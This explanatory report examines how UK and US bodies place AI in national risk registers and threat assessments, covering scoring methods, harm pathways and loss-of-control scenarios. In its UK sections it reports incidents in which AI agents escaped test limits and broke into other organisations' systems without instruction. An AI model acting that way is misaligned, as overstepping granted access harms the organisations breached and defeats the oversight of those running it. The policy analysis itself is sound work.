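# How national and international bodies classify AI in technology risk assessment

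## Risk registers, threat assessments and the places AI can take in them

In a national risk assessment, a government tries to work out which emergencies and long-term problems could do the country most harm, so that it can prepare for them. The result is usually a risk register, a published or internal list of the risks that a body judges most serious. Most registers give each risk one score for likelihood and another for the damage it would do. Typical entries are pandemics, floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks. International organisations keep similar lists for the whole world.

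Artificial intelligence now appears in many risk registers and threat assessments, though not always in the same position. Unlike a flood, which is one kind of event, AI is a technology, and the harms people associate with it range from forged videos and lost jobs to engineered diseases and software that its operators can no longer stop. Whoever compiles a register has to decide whether to give these harms one entry, many or none. The decision has practical effects because an entry usually comes with a scenario to plan for and an official responsible for the planning.

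### How a government builds a register

The United Kingdom is a convenient model because it publishes its method step by step. Its National Risk Register is the public version of the internal National Security Risk Assessment. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), is for people who plan for emergencies, including those in businesses and voluntary organisations.

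According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials compiling the 2023 edition of the register began by consulting government departments, the devolved administrations, scientists, universities and industry about which risks to include. They sought a representative range of risks rather than a complete list, reasoning that many different causes lead to the same consequences. A hospital that loses electricity needs a generator whether a storm or a saboteur cut the line. Planners preparing for such consequences therefore have little need to know whether an AI system was among the causes, but anyone trying to prevent the harm does need to know.

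Each risk then needs a scenario. Nobody can put a probability on "cyber attack" in general, because the phrase covers everything from a defaced web page to a week without banking services. Officials therefore write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the most serious plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. According to guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), every entry must have one because the assessment could otherwise compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the pandemic scenario is a disease from an unknown pathogen that causes symptoms in up to half of the population.

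Officials then score each scenario for likelihood and impact. Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within five years for accidents and natural events, or within two years for deliberate attacks. The period for attacks is shorter because attackers change their plans and tools quickly. Officials can use data and models to estimate the likelihood of a storm or an accident. For an attack, according to the Cabinet Office, they assess the intent and capability of possible attackers and the vulnerability of their targets, then combine the three judgements into a single percentage. Impact covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international relations and the environment. Panels of experts from inside and outside government challenge the results, and each score has a confidence rating.

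The two scores give the risk its position on a matrix, a five-by-five grid with likelihood along one axis and impact along the other. The likelihood scores stand for these ranges:

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | above 25% |

Each step up the likelihood scale multiplies the likelihood by about five, and the impact scale is logarithmic too. The top likelihood score starts at only 25% because every risk on the register is fairly unlikely. In the 2026 edition, the unknown-pathogen pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which puts it near the corner of the grid for the gravest risks. A national power outage has the same catastrophic impact but a lower likelihood. The grid lets a reader compare a disease with a blackout at a glance, but it hides differences between risks in the same box.

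Two of the Cabinet Office's rules, one for splitting risks and one for grouping them, matter a good deal for AI. Officials add scenarios to a risk when these would have "substantially different impacts or require significantly different planning", so coastal, river and surface-water flooding each have their own. They also group some of the most sensitive risks, partly for secrecy and partly because the grouped risks call for similar preparations, and plot each group as a single point at the average of its risks' scores.

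Every risk also has an owner. Kate Dearden, a minister in the business department, told Parliament in December 2025 that each register risk in her department's care has a designated owner, and that the Secretary of State and the department's top civil servant are ultimately responsible (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Business and Trade*, 2025).

Other bodies use only some of these steps. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) applies the same scenarios and 1-to-5 scores to health alone. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) is instead based on a survey of more than 1,300 experts about 33 global risks, each an event or condition that would hurt a significant share of the world's economic output, population or natural resources. Such a survey records what informed people worry about, and it does not require a detailed scenario or a responsible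 ministry for each risk.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

A hazard is a process, event or activity that can cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it, so earthquakes and bombings are both hazards. Definitions of "threat" vary more. The 2015 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* reserved the word for malicious attacks and used "hazard" for natural events, whereas FEMA, the US emergency agency, teaches a definition that also includes natural occurrences. Terrorism specialists use the narrowest definition. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), by the US research institute RAND, a person or organisation is a threat only if they have both the intent and the capability to do damage. The *Risk Lexicon* of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) likewise distinguishes a threat from an adversary, who may have the intent but lack the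 capability.

That distinction explains much of the official concern about AI. A group that wants to poison a reservoir but does not know how is an adversary. If an AI system supplies the missing knowledge, the group becomes a threat even though its aims have not changed.

A threat assessment examines who such actors are, what they intend and what they can do. It can cover the same dangers as a risk register under quite different headings. RAND points out that intelligence agencies usually think in terms of groups of attackers, because their job is to find and stop them, while officials who allocate money for protection need to know which targets are in danger and from what type of attack.

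The remaining two terms are simpler. Vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat or hazard do damage, and consequence is the harm that follows. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a framework for policymakers from a Washington think tank, joins the terms in a formula that is common in American national-security work:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

To calculate with it, analysts need a number for each term. RAND measures threat as the probability that a specific target suffers a specific type of attack in a specific period. For vulnerability, the IADC Lexicon's *Vulnerability (degree)* entry, a glossary text that reproduces the DHS wording, gives the common measure for intentional attacks: the likelihood that an attack succeeds, given that somebody attempts it. Consequence may be a number of deaths or a sum of money. The formula then becomes:

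Risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequence

If the period is a year, the answer is an average yearly loss, which is how RAND urged DHS to define terrorism risk.

An invented water company faces a 20% chance each year that someone tries to break into its control systems. Staff miss one attempt in ten, and when they miss it the security equipment fails three times in ten, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. (Both failure rates come from a worked example in the DHS lexicon.) A successful attack costs £100 million. The risk is therefore 0.2 × 0.03 × £100 million, or £0.6 million a year, although in nearly every year the company loses nothing. If attackers gained an AI system that writes malicious code and convincing emails, and this made attempts twice as likely and doubled the share that staff miss, the risk would rise fourfold to 0.4 × 0.06 × £100 million,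 or £2.4 million a year.

In the British matrix, the likelihood score for an attack corresponds to the first two factors together, and the impact score to the third. Over the two years that British officials use for attacks, the chance of a successful break-in at the invented company rises from about 1.2% to about 4.7%, but both figures get a likelihood score of 3.

The formula is mainly useful for showing where a government can intervene. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of polio, where mass vaccination reduced the population's vulnerability and the spread of the disease, and so greatly reduced the risk even though the virus survived. It also warns against reading the formula as a literal equation, because changing one factor can change another. An attacker who meets a stronger defence may go elsewhere, which DHS calls threat shifting, so reducing vulnerability at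 one site can raise the threat at another. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) endorsed a weaker claim, that risk is some function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and called this a suitable way to break risk into parts.

*Converging Risks* concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable of the general-purpose systems that can write, program, plan and analyse. It argues that these systems may raise risk in three ways at once, by increasing what attackers can do, adding complexity to systems that people already struggle to inspect, and leaving less time to respond when something goes wrong. Threat and vulnerability can also overlap. If people fail to supervise a powerful AI system properly, that failure is a vulnerability, and the system that escapes supervision may then become a threat itself, with no human attacker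 behind it.

### Three kinds of pathway from AI to harm

A threat pathway is the chain of causes that leads from an AI system, through people or infrastructure, to a particular harm. A common way to classify these pathways is as misuse, malfunction or societal harm.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. For example, a criminal might have a chatbot write a program that locks a hospital's records, then demand a ransom. This kind of risk fits existing assessment methods best because it has an attacker with intentions, a target with weaknesses and a date of attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a short companion to the main framework, analyses a cyber attack in these terms. AI shortens the steps from reconnaissance to break-in, so people who already meant harm can act faster and against more targets.

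Malfunction is harm from an AI system that behaves in ways its developers or users did not intend. For example, an AI controller on an electricity network might misread a faulty sensor and cut off power to a city. The formula can still work if its first factor becomes the chance of a failure instead of the chance of an attack, but a new type of system may have hardly any record of failures from which to estimate that chance. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people find it hard or impossible to regain it. Its probability is the hardest to estimate, because experts disagree about whether AI is heading towards such systems at all.

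Societal harm comes from the wide use of AI even when each system works as its makers intended and each user means well. If thousands of firms hand their junior office work to AI within a few years, a generation of young people may struggle to start a career. It is hard to say what the likelihood score would measure in this case, because there is no single event that could happen within five years. Planners can invent one, such as a sudden jump in unemployment, but the register then leaves out the slower form of the harm.

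### Four places for AI on official lists

Suppose the attack on the water company is real and officials want to record AI's part in attacks of this type. They could give AI its own entry in the risk register, which would make the threat easy to find and one department responsible for it. But that department would also have to choose a reasonable worst-case scenario, and a single scenario can hardly represent a poisoned water supply, a failed electricity controller and a forged election video.

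Those who compile a risk register can also keep an AI-assisted cyber attack under cyber attacks, as they would have before AI, and treat AI as a factor that makes the attack more likely or more severe. The 2026 British register has a new entry for cyber attacks on water infrastructure, and the UK government notes in its guide that AI can make cyber attacks faster and more efficient and can enable less skilled people to carry them out. A biological attack can be handled the same way, since AI might help someone make the pathogen. This approach keeps people who understand water systems or diseases in charge of the planning. However, the register then doesn't show in one place how much AI adds to the risks overall, and a malfunction unlike any existing entry may not fit anywhere in it.

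A third option is to treat AI as a long-term trend, assessing the growing power of AI systems and the country's reliance on them rather than a particular attack. This suits societal harm, which builds up over years. The UK government calls such challenges chronic risks, as distinct from acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. Its separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* has an entry on the effects of AI's use and capability under technology and cyber security. The government assesses chronic risks by a different method, so this entry does not appear on the matrix beside floods and pandemics.

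Finally, a body can write a list that covers only AI. The attack on the water company might be listed under misuse, a few lines from a discriminatory hiring program and a model that deceives its testers. Such a list has room for distinctions that would not fit in a general register, but a finance minister could not use it to decide whether to spend the next million on AI risks or on flood barriers.

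One body may put AI in several of these places at once, sometimes deliberately. The UK government, for example, lists AI as a chronic risk and also requires the owners of acute risks to show, at every update, how AI and other chronic risks interact with those acute risks and make them worse.

Official documents also classify AI by regulatory tier, which is easy to confuse with its place in a risk register. A regulator may sort AI products into tiers by how much harm they could do, and impose stricter duties on the higher tiers. The Federation of American Scientists recommends something similar for the most capable systems, with tighter security, access controls and incident reporting where a model could create outsized risk. These rules set out what a developer or user must do before and after a product's release, while a national register covers what could happen to the country and who should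 prepare for it. The two classifications need not match. A program that ranks job applicants might belong in a strict regulatory tier because it can wrong the people it ranks, yet fall far below the threshold for a national emergency. A foreign criminal group's home-made hacking tool might belong on the register even though no regulator will ever be able to assign it a tier.

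## United Kingdom: AI as a long-term risk

Since 2023 the British government has listed AI among the serious risks to the country, but classifies it as a long-term challenge. Unlike floods and pandemics, AI therefore has no worst-case scenario or scores. The government adopted this classification during a wider reorganisation of the National Risk Register and has kept it through two further editions. Over that period, AI systems have become much more capable, and some have broken into other organisations' computers without being told to.

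### AI in three editions of the register

AI first appeared in the UK Government's *National Risk Register* in the 2023 edition. The 2020 edition had listed emergencies alongside chronic risks such as serious and organised crime, which has no beginning or end. In 2023 the government removed chronic risks from the main entries, because the register's readers are mostly people who plan for emergencies, and promised to assess these risks through a separate process. It kept short descriptions of four of them at the end of the chapter on method: climate change, resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, organised crime and AI.

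The description of AI is mostly about policy. The government mentions "a range of potential risks" without listing them, then turns to the AI safety summit it was about to host, its 2021 AI strategy and a promised central function to identify and monitor AI risks. An earlier paragraph gives two examples of harm: AI could increase misinformation or, if the country handled it badly, make the economy less competitive. It also describes AI's implications as "spanning chronic and acute risks", so even then officials did not regard AI as purely a slow problem.

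Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers did not know what to do about it, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). He wanted a sub-committee of the National Security Council to follow the subject. Jones presented the 2026 edition to Parliament as Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister.

The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), published in January of that year, gave AI even less space. It kept the sentence about misinformation and competitiveness, dropped the separate description, and listed "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)" in a table of 26 chronic risks. The government kept the assessments behind the table secret until 8 July 2025, when it published them in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

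The UK government published a newer register on 14 July 2026, with 95 risks instead of 89. In its guide to the new edition, it again gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change. The changes were to acute risks. Officials added seven, according to the Cabinet Office press release *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. These include cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, which the department connects with the rapid spread of AI. Some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. AI therefore influenced the 2026 register as a reason to take cyber attacks more seriously. None of the additions the government describes is an accident in which an AI system acts on its own.

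The Cabinet Office took the same view in a progress report released with the register. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) places AI under "longer term challenges", with risks to the economy, jobs and social trust.

### How officials assess a risk that they do not score

The division between acute and chronic risks matters when officials try to quantify them. "Digital resilience failure", an acute risk added in 2026, draws on the worldwide IT outage caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024. It scores 4 for both likelihood and impact. The 2025 register's examples of an impact of 4 include 201 to 1,000 deaths, or costs in the billions of pounds.

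The effect of AI on office jobs could not be scored in the same way because it is a gradual change, not a single event. The UK government's Chronic Risks Analysis says more broadly that chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective".

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science therefore developed a different method. They collected published evidence on each risk and had academics and officials from across government challenge it. To explore possible futures, they used existing government scenarios and held workshops where there were none. They then mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. A finished assessment contains the current evidence, the country's weak points, some countermeasures and several possible futures, followed by a diagram of links to other risks.

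The government also gives an example of how a business or public body can use the results. A group of colleagues picks three chronic risks: AI, changing cyber threats and skills shortages. They combine these into a short story in which criminals use AI to design ransomware, a type of program that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Attacks become more frequent and severe, and many firms remain exposed because they cannot hire enough people to defend their systems. The group then works out what would follow after two to three years, three to five years and five to twenty years, and decides what to change now and what to stop doing.

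An exercise like this can reveal a weakness that a score would not, in this case the shortage of staff. The group cannot use it to decide how much to spend, because nobody has estimated how likely the scenario is. For the same reason, the list does not show whether the government considers AI more dangerous than plant pests, another of the 26 risks.

Officials also update the two assessments at different speeds. Since 2025 they have been able to revise acute risks as often as the evidence requires. The public assessment of AI, in the Chronic Risks Analysis, dates from mid-2025, and the next edition is due before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

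### What the AI entry covers

The analysis has seven themes, and AI is one of five risks under technology and cyber security. The other four are cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms, the dominance of global technology companies, and end-to-end encryption. The government has held back the assessment of end-to-end encryption for further review.

The AI entry is four pages long and concentrates on frontier AI, though officials note that many of the risks apply to other systems too. They are concerned because the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, by the government's figures, and the models' abilities have grown with it. They then briefly describe about a dozen harms. The table below sorts these by pathway, which the government did not do, but the links in the right-hand column come from the government.

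| Harm in the AI entry | Pathway | Other risk to which the government links it |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing disinformation | Misuse | Disinformation and misinformation (chronic) |
| Fraud | Misuse | Fraud and illicit finance (chronic) |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | Misuse | None |
| Cyber attacks, including by less skilled people | Misuse | Cyber attack (acute) |
| Design of biological weapons | Misuse | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attack (acute) |
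| Data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful training data | Misuse that causes malfunction | None |
| Biased decisions | Malfunction | Disproportionate impacts on vulnerable persons (chronic) |
| Loss of privacy and breach of copyright | Societal harm | None |
| Lost jobs and lower tax revenue | Societal harm | Disproportionate impacts on vulnerable persons (chronic) |
| Concentration of market power | Societal harm | Dominance of global technology companies (chronic) |
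| Global inequality | Societal harm | None |
| Higher energy use | Societal harm | None |

The government also links AI to serious and organised crime, because gangs that use AI may become more effective and harder to detect. Many of these harms therefore appear elsewhere in British risk documents, under headings that do not mention AI. Grouping them under AI can still help officials describe connections they might miss in separate entries. For example, officials suggest that AI-made disinformation could increase mistrust of government and the media, especially among people whose jobs AI has affected.

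But the entry gives some very different dangers similar amounts of space. The possible use of AI to design a biological weapon gets one short phrase in the diagram of links, about as much as more convincing fraud. The countermeasures are just as mixed, including the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and a new laboratory for AI security research, but also the NHS AI Lab, which brought health services and technology companies together.

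The four-page entry does not mention loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control, although the government considers that possibility elsewhere. The closest statement is that advances in AI risk "outpacing safety measures". When the entry describes AI systems going wrong, it refers to biased or harmful output.

### The technology department's own register

On 25 February 2026, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered a written parliamentary question about whether the next National Risk Register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. In his answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) did not commit to including or excluding them. He noted that officials keep every scenario under review, that the 2025 register already refers to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covers AI. He also pointed to a separate AI risk register at the Department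 for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which covers "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK" and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

Jarvis disclosed that the register exists, that it covers national security, defence, the economy and society, and that it includes loss of control. He did not describe the scenarios, name anyone responsible for them, or say whether officials score them. The register may well result from the 2023 promise to monitor AI risks centrally, though Jarvis did not connect the two.

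It is also unclear which department keeps the register now. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, about recent AI incidents. The address on the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), suggests that Narayan had by then moved to the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

Earlier in the year, as a junior minister at DSIT, Narayan was asked how the government coordinates its preparations for loss of control. His answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), described research. The AI Security Institute studies abilities that might help AI evade human control, and it runs a funding programme of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow their operators' goals. Narayan named no coordinating body, emergency plan or exercise. This does not prove that none exists,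 since governments keep some plans secret.

Another questioner asked how DSIT defines loss of control and whether other departments share the definition. Departments would need a common definition to plan for the same scenario. Narayan spoke of models "behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways", a phrase broad enough to include an ordinary software fault.

DSIT's register lists loss of control, but the public AI entry does not. The National Risk Register has a wider purpose, because businesses and voluntary organisations use it to make their own plans. They cannot prepare for a scenario they have not seen.

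### Why the government treats AI as chronic

The government gives its reasons in several documents, and one concerns the kind of response that a risk needs. In 2023, the UK Government explained that acute risks may need an emergency response, such as evacuations or bottled water, while chronic risks need changes in strategy, operations or policy. This distinction clearly fits much of the AI entry. Emergency services can't fix a biased hiring program or a shortage of junior office jobs, but Parliament can change the law and schools can change what they teach.

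The register's design is another reason, because officials plan for the consequences that risks have in common, whatever the cause. A separate scenario for an AI-assisted attack on a waterworks might only duplicate the existing plan for a water failure. The owner of each acute risk must still consider how AI could contribute to it.

Evidence is also scarce. The House of Lords Library describes the pathways to loss of control as theoretical, and its likelihood and severity as uncertain. Narayan calls the government's approach to emerging AI risks "long-term" and "science-led", which makes sense if researchers still have to find out how real the danger is. If officials made up a percentage before they had enough evidence, people could mistake it for knowledge and spend money on the wrong preparations.

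In 2023 officials also expected generative AI, which produces text, images and program code, to mostly amplify existing risks. This forecast supported their classification, because if AI makes existing crimes easier, it fits naturally under the entries for those crimes.

Much of what followed fits the forecast. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Better detection may explain part of the rise. Cyber attacks were on the register well before 2026, and AI has made more of them possible.

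The forecast fits less well with incidents in which nobody intended an attack. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped the limits of a test, and OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other organisations' systems in a separate incident. Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* reports that an OpenAI agent also gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. The damage was of a familiar kind, since people have broken into computers for decades, but the cause was new because no criminal or foreign state had set out to do it.

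Such incidents could become more serious as AI systems manage longer tasks without help. The AI Security Institute measures the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete by itself. It first found that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was five months or less. ITPro reports that the strongest models released since then are improving even faster. In late 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned MPs of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI moved closer to building its own successors without human control.

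### The case for an acute scenario

The UK government defines an acute risk as a discrete event that requires urgent action. An AI agent that escaped from a test and disabled a hospital network would meet that definition. A critic could therefore accept that AI's effect on employment is a chronic risk and still argue that the current classification is incomplete without an acute AI scenario.

The government strengthened this argument on 12 October 2026, when it announced that it would prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI (WAM, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). According to Qazinform, it warned that such incidents could unfold faster and have a wider impact than the emergencies that existing response mechanisms can handle. If so, it is no longer enough to plan for consequences that many risks share, such as a hospital losing its water supply.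 Tankers could still bring water, but somebody would also have to stop an AI system that kept acting while the responders worked. Such an incident would seem to qualify for its own scenario under the register's rule for splitting risks.

State bodies had already given similar warnings. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The same speaker cited the AI Security Institute's worst case, a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" (House of Lords, *Superintelligent AI*). Both statements describe possible future events and give little indication of how likely they are.

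But the register includes other risks that have a low likelihood or an unknown cause. The 2025 edition lists an accident at a British nuclear site with a likelihood below 0.2% and a catastrophic impact. For a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, planners assume how many people would fall ill and work out what the country would need.

An AI scenario could follow the same pattern. It could describe AI agents that escape from a company's test, spread through a cloud provider that banks and hospitals rely on, and take engineers ten days to remove. Officials could use it to ask who has the authority to make the provider shut down its machines, which services should return first, and how the public would get reliable information. The answers would be useful even if nobody could give more than a rough estimate of the scenario's likelihood.

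That figure would be difficult to estimate because runaway agents don't fit the register's procedures for attacks or accidents. They search for weaknesses as a human attacker would, but no person intends the harm, and there are too few past cases for a statistical estimate.

The estimate also depends on how severe the event has to be. In October Narayan called a major cyber attack like the Australian breach "likely, if not inevitable" in Britain, as ITPro reported. On the probability scale officials use for the register, "likely" means 55–75%, which would get the highest likelihood score. But a minister's speech is not a formal assessment, and the register's scores are for the worst plausible version of a risk, which would be far more severe than access to a portal for health statistics.

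A single scenario could also narrow planners' attention. Before Covid-19, the government based its pandemic scenario on influenza, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised. It has since begun to use more varied scenarios for the same risk. Loss of control would probably need several scenarios too, since an agent that steals data and one that interferes with a power network would need different responders. The task is still possible, as analysts in Australia have already used the British method to score five AI threats.

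The government has started work on its response without changing the classification. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are developing ways to deal with incidents involving autonomous agents, and ministers are considering how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told ITPro that the October plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that any duty to report might apply only to operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident.

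An acute entry would not address her objection, because a risk register creates no duties for AI companies. But the entry would make one department responsible for planning, response and recovery, and the businesses and voluntary organisations that use the register would see the scenario. Officials could begin before the next edition, because the process they adopted in 2025 lets them add a new risk to the classified assessment between editions.

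## United States: three official ways of placing AI

American officials classify AI in at least three ways, depending on who will use the result. Intelligence agencies treat it mainly as a technology in which a rival could overtake the United States. A study for the Department of Homeland Security, carried out under an Act of Congress, groups it with asteroids and nuclear war. Guidelines for companies that run power networks and other essential services divide AI risks by how the harm begins. None of the three scores AI for likelihood and impact, as the British register does for floods.

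### The intelligence agencies' annual assessment

Congress requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, to publish an annual assessment of the most direct and serious threats to the country, mainly over the coming year. The assessment has no worst-case scenarios, so how ODNI arranges the headings largely determines which threats a reader notices.

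ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) is arranged by perpetrator. It begins with drug traffickers, terrorists and other criminals, then covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. AI has no heading of its own and appears only under China and Russia, usually with a specific purpose. ODNI judged that the Chinese military probably planned to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to create fake news, imitate people and support cyber attacks. It also described AI-generated news anchors that pro-China accounts had used to stir up arguments about abortion and immigration. Under Russia, it described the use of AI in forged videos and anti-drone equipment.

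This arrangement suits misuse by a foreign state, because it links each AI capability to an actor whose intentions analysts can study. Accidents do not fit naturally because they have no perpetrator, and the 2025 edition contains nothing about AI systems failing or escaping control.

A year later, ODNI changed the structure of its threat assessment. Wang (2026), in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, lists the new assessment's three main parts as the homeland, technological challenges and "diverse threat vectors", which include cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and regional conflicts. In ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), AI has its own heading under technological challenges, next to quantum computing.

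The new heading organises this part of the assessment by technology, but much of the threat is still a rival state. In about a page, ODNI argues that leadership in AI gives the United States an advantage and that other countries' progress threatens it. It names China as the most capable competitor and explains why advanced computer chips matter. It also notes that armies have already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions.

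The entry briefly mentions loss of control twice. Near the start, ODNI calls it essential that humans keep control of the machines and of how people use AI. After describing military and intelligence uses, it adds that these need careful engineering to "mitigate risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment. ODNI does not specify what an autonomous system might do, how likely this is or who would respond.

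The entry on quantum computing, by contrast, explains clearly how the technology could cause harm. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the encryption that protects financial, medical and government data. ODNI describes this danger even though no country has built such a machine. Under weapons of mass destruction, it also warns that advances in biotechnology could lead to the accidental release of a pathogen. The one-year focus and the emphasis on hostile actors therefore cannot fully explain why there is no comparable description of an AI accident. Four months after publication, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone having ordered an attack.

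Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) is only partly right to describe AI in the new edition as a force that cuts across the other threats. The AI entry briefly mentions cyber operations and weapons design. But ODNI's cyber section, which covers Chinese and North Korean hackers in some detail, does not mention AI, and neither does the section on weapons of mass destruction. By comparison, the Federation of American Scientists names cyber attacks, manipulated media and weapons of mass destruction as existing risks that AI makes worse.

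As Defense One points out, the 2026 edition has no meaningful discussion of AI in disinformation or election interference, which officials had discussed at length in 2024. ODNI still lists disinformation among Russia's methods but no longer connects it with AI. The new structure may have contributed, because an entry about a technology doesn't have to cover each rival's use of it. Politics may also explain the change, since the Trump administration has closed or cut back government work against misinformation. The published assessments can't show which mattered more.

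Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, went further when she presented the assessment to the Senate on 18 March 2026, warning in her prepared statement of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people" (Gabbard, 2026). She also predicted that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats, and gave the example of criminals or other "cyber actors" who used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort money from governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One attributes this operation to China, but Gabbard named no state in her prepared text. Analysts would have to settle who was responsible before placing the case in an assessment arranged by perpetrator, but they could include it immediately under a heading for AI or cyber attacks.

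A June 2026 draft amendment in Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) instead emphasises what AI systems can do. Its list includes help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber attacks, autonomy, strategic deception, and research that produces still more powerful AI. This would let analysts follow a dangerous capability whether it first appeared in a Chinese laboratory or an American one. Autonomy and deception would also become subjects for intelligence work in their own right. But analysts would still have to connect each capability to somebody who intends harm, or to a way for the system to do harm on its own.

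### AI among the global catastrophes

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 covers a much smaller class of events over a much longer period. Congress required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the emergency agency, to coordinate an assessment of events that could seriously set back human civilisation or end it within the next 30 years. The department commissioned the assessment from a research centre that RAND runs for it, so the conclusions are RAND's and not necessarily the government's.

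Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, examined six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each they tried to establish the likelihood, the consequences, the causes and whether the risk would change over the next decade. Their results on likelihood show how poorly AI fits beside the others:

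| Hazard | Likelihood, according to Willis and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km across | Roughly once in 10 million years |
| Supervolcano | Roughly once in 15,000 years |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Below 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to above 80% |
| Pandemic | Natural pandemics will increase; little evidence about engineered ones |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" |

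Geologists can estimate the likelihood of a supervolcano from past eruptions. One eruption every 15,000 years gives a probability of about 0.2% over the Act's 30 years, so a supervolcano could be placed on a matrix like the British one. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or the consequences, and little rigorous modelling to use instead. "Deep uncertainty" usually means that experts can't agree on how a system works or which probabilities to use.

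Estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war are hardly more useful to a planner, since they range from almost zero to more than 80%. But researchers know what nuclear weapons do to a city, while with AI they are also unsure what the catastrophe would look like. The likelihood of both hazards depends on human decisions, so it can't be determined from past events.

Willis and colleagues treat AI both as a possible direct cause of catastrophe and as something that could increase the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. An AI system that speeds up military decisions, for instance, might leave a president less time to question a false warning of a missile attack. AI could also cause catastrophe directly by destabilising governments, economies and infrastructure, or by leading to what they call human disempowerment, in which people lose the ability to decide their own future.

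The diagram comparing the hazards by geographic reach and quality of evidence gives separate positions to "AI's effects on existing risks" and "unaligned artificial general intelligence". The second is an AI system with broad, human-like abilities whose goals conflict with those of people. The separation makes sense because different specialists would have to respond to each. Epidemiologists and laboratories can do a great deal about an AI-assisted pandemic but little about an unaligned AI system.

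Under this approach, entries can overlap. The pandemic entry covers diseases made with synthetic biology, and the AI entry covers AI's contribution to pandemics. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, the outbreak would belong in both. The overlap is harmless while officials only describe the risks, but if they later estimated the size of each risk and added the estimates, they would count the same outbreak twice.

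The options for governments in the assessment vary by hazard. For AI, Willis and colleagues list many preventive measures, such as building safer systems, pausing development until safety procedures exist, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions and retaining the ability to undo changes to a system. They mark response and recovery "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. For supervolcanoes, nobody knows a credible way to prevent an eruption, but officials can prepare warnings and evacuations.

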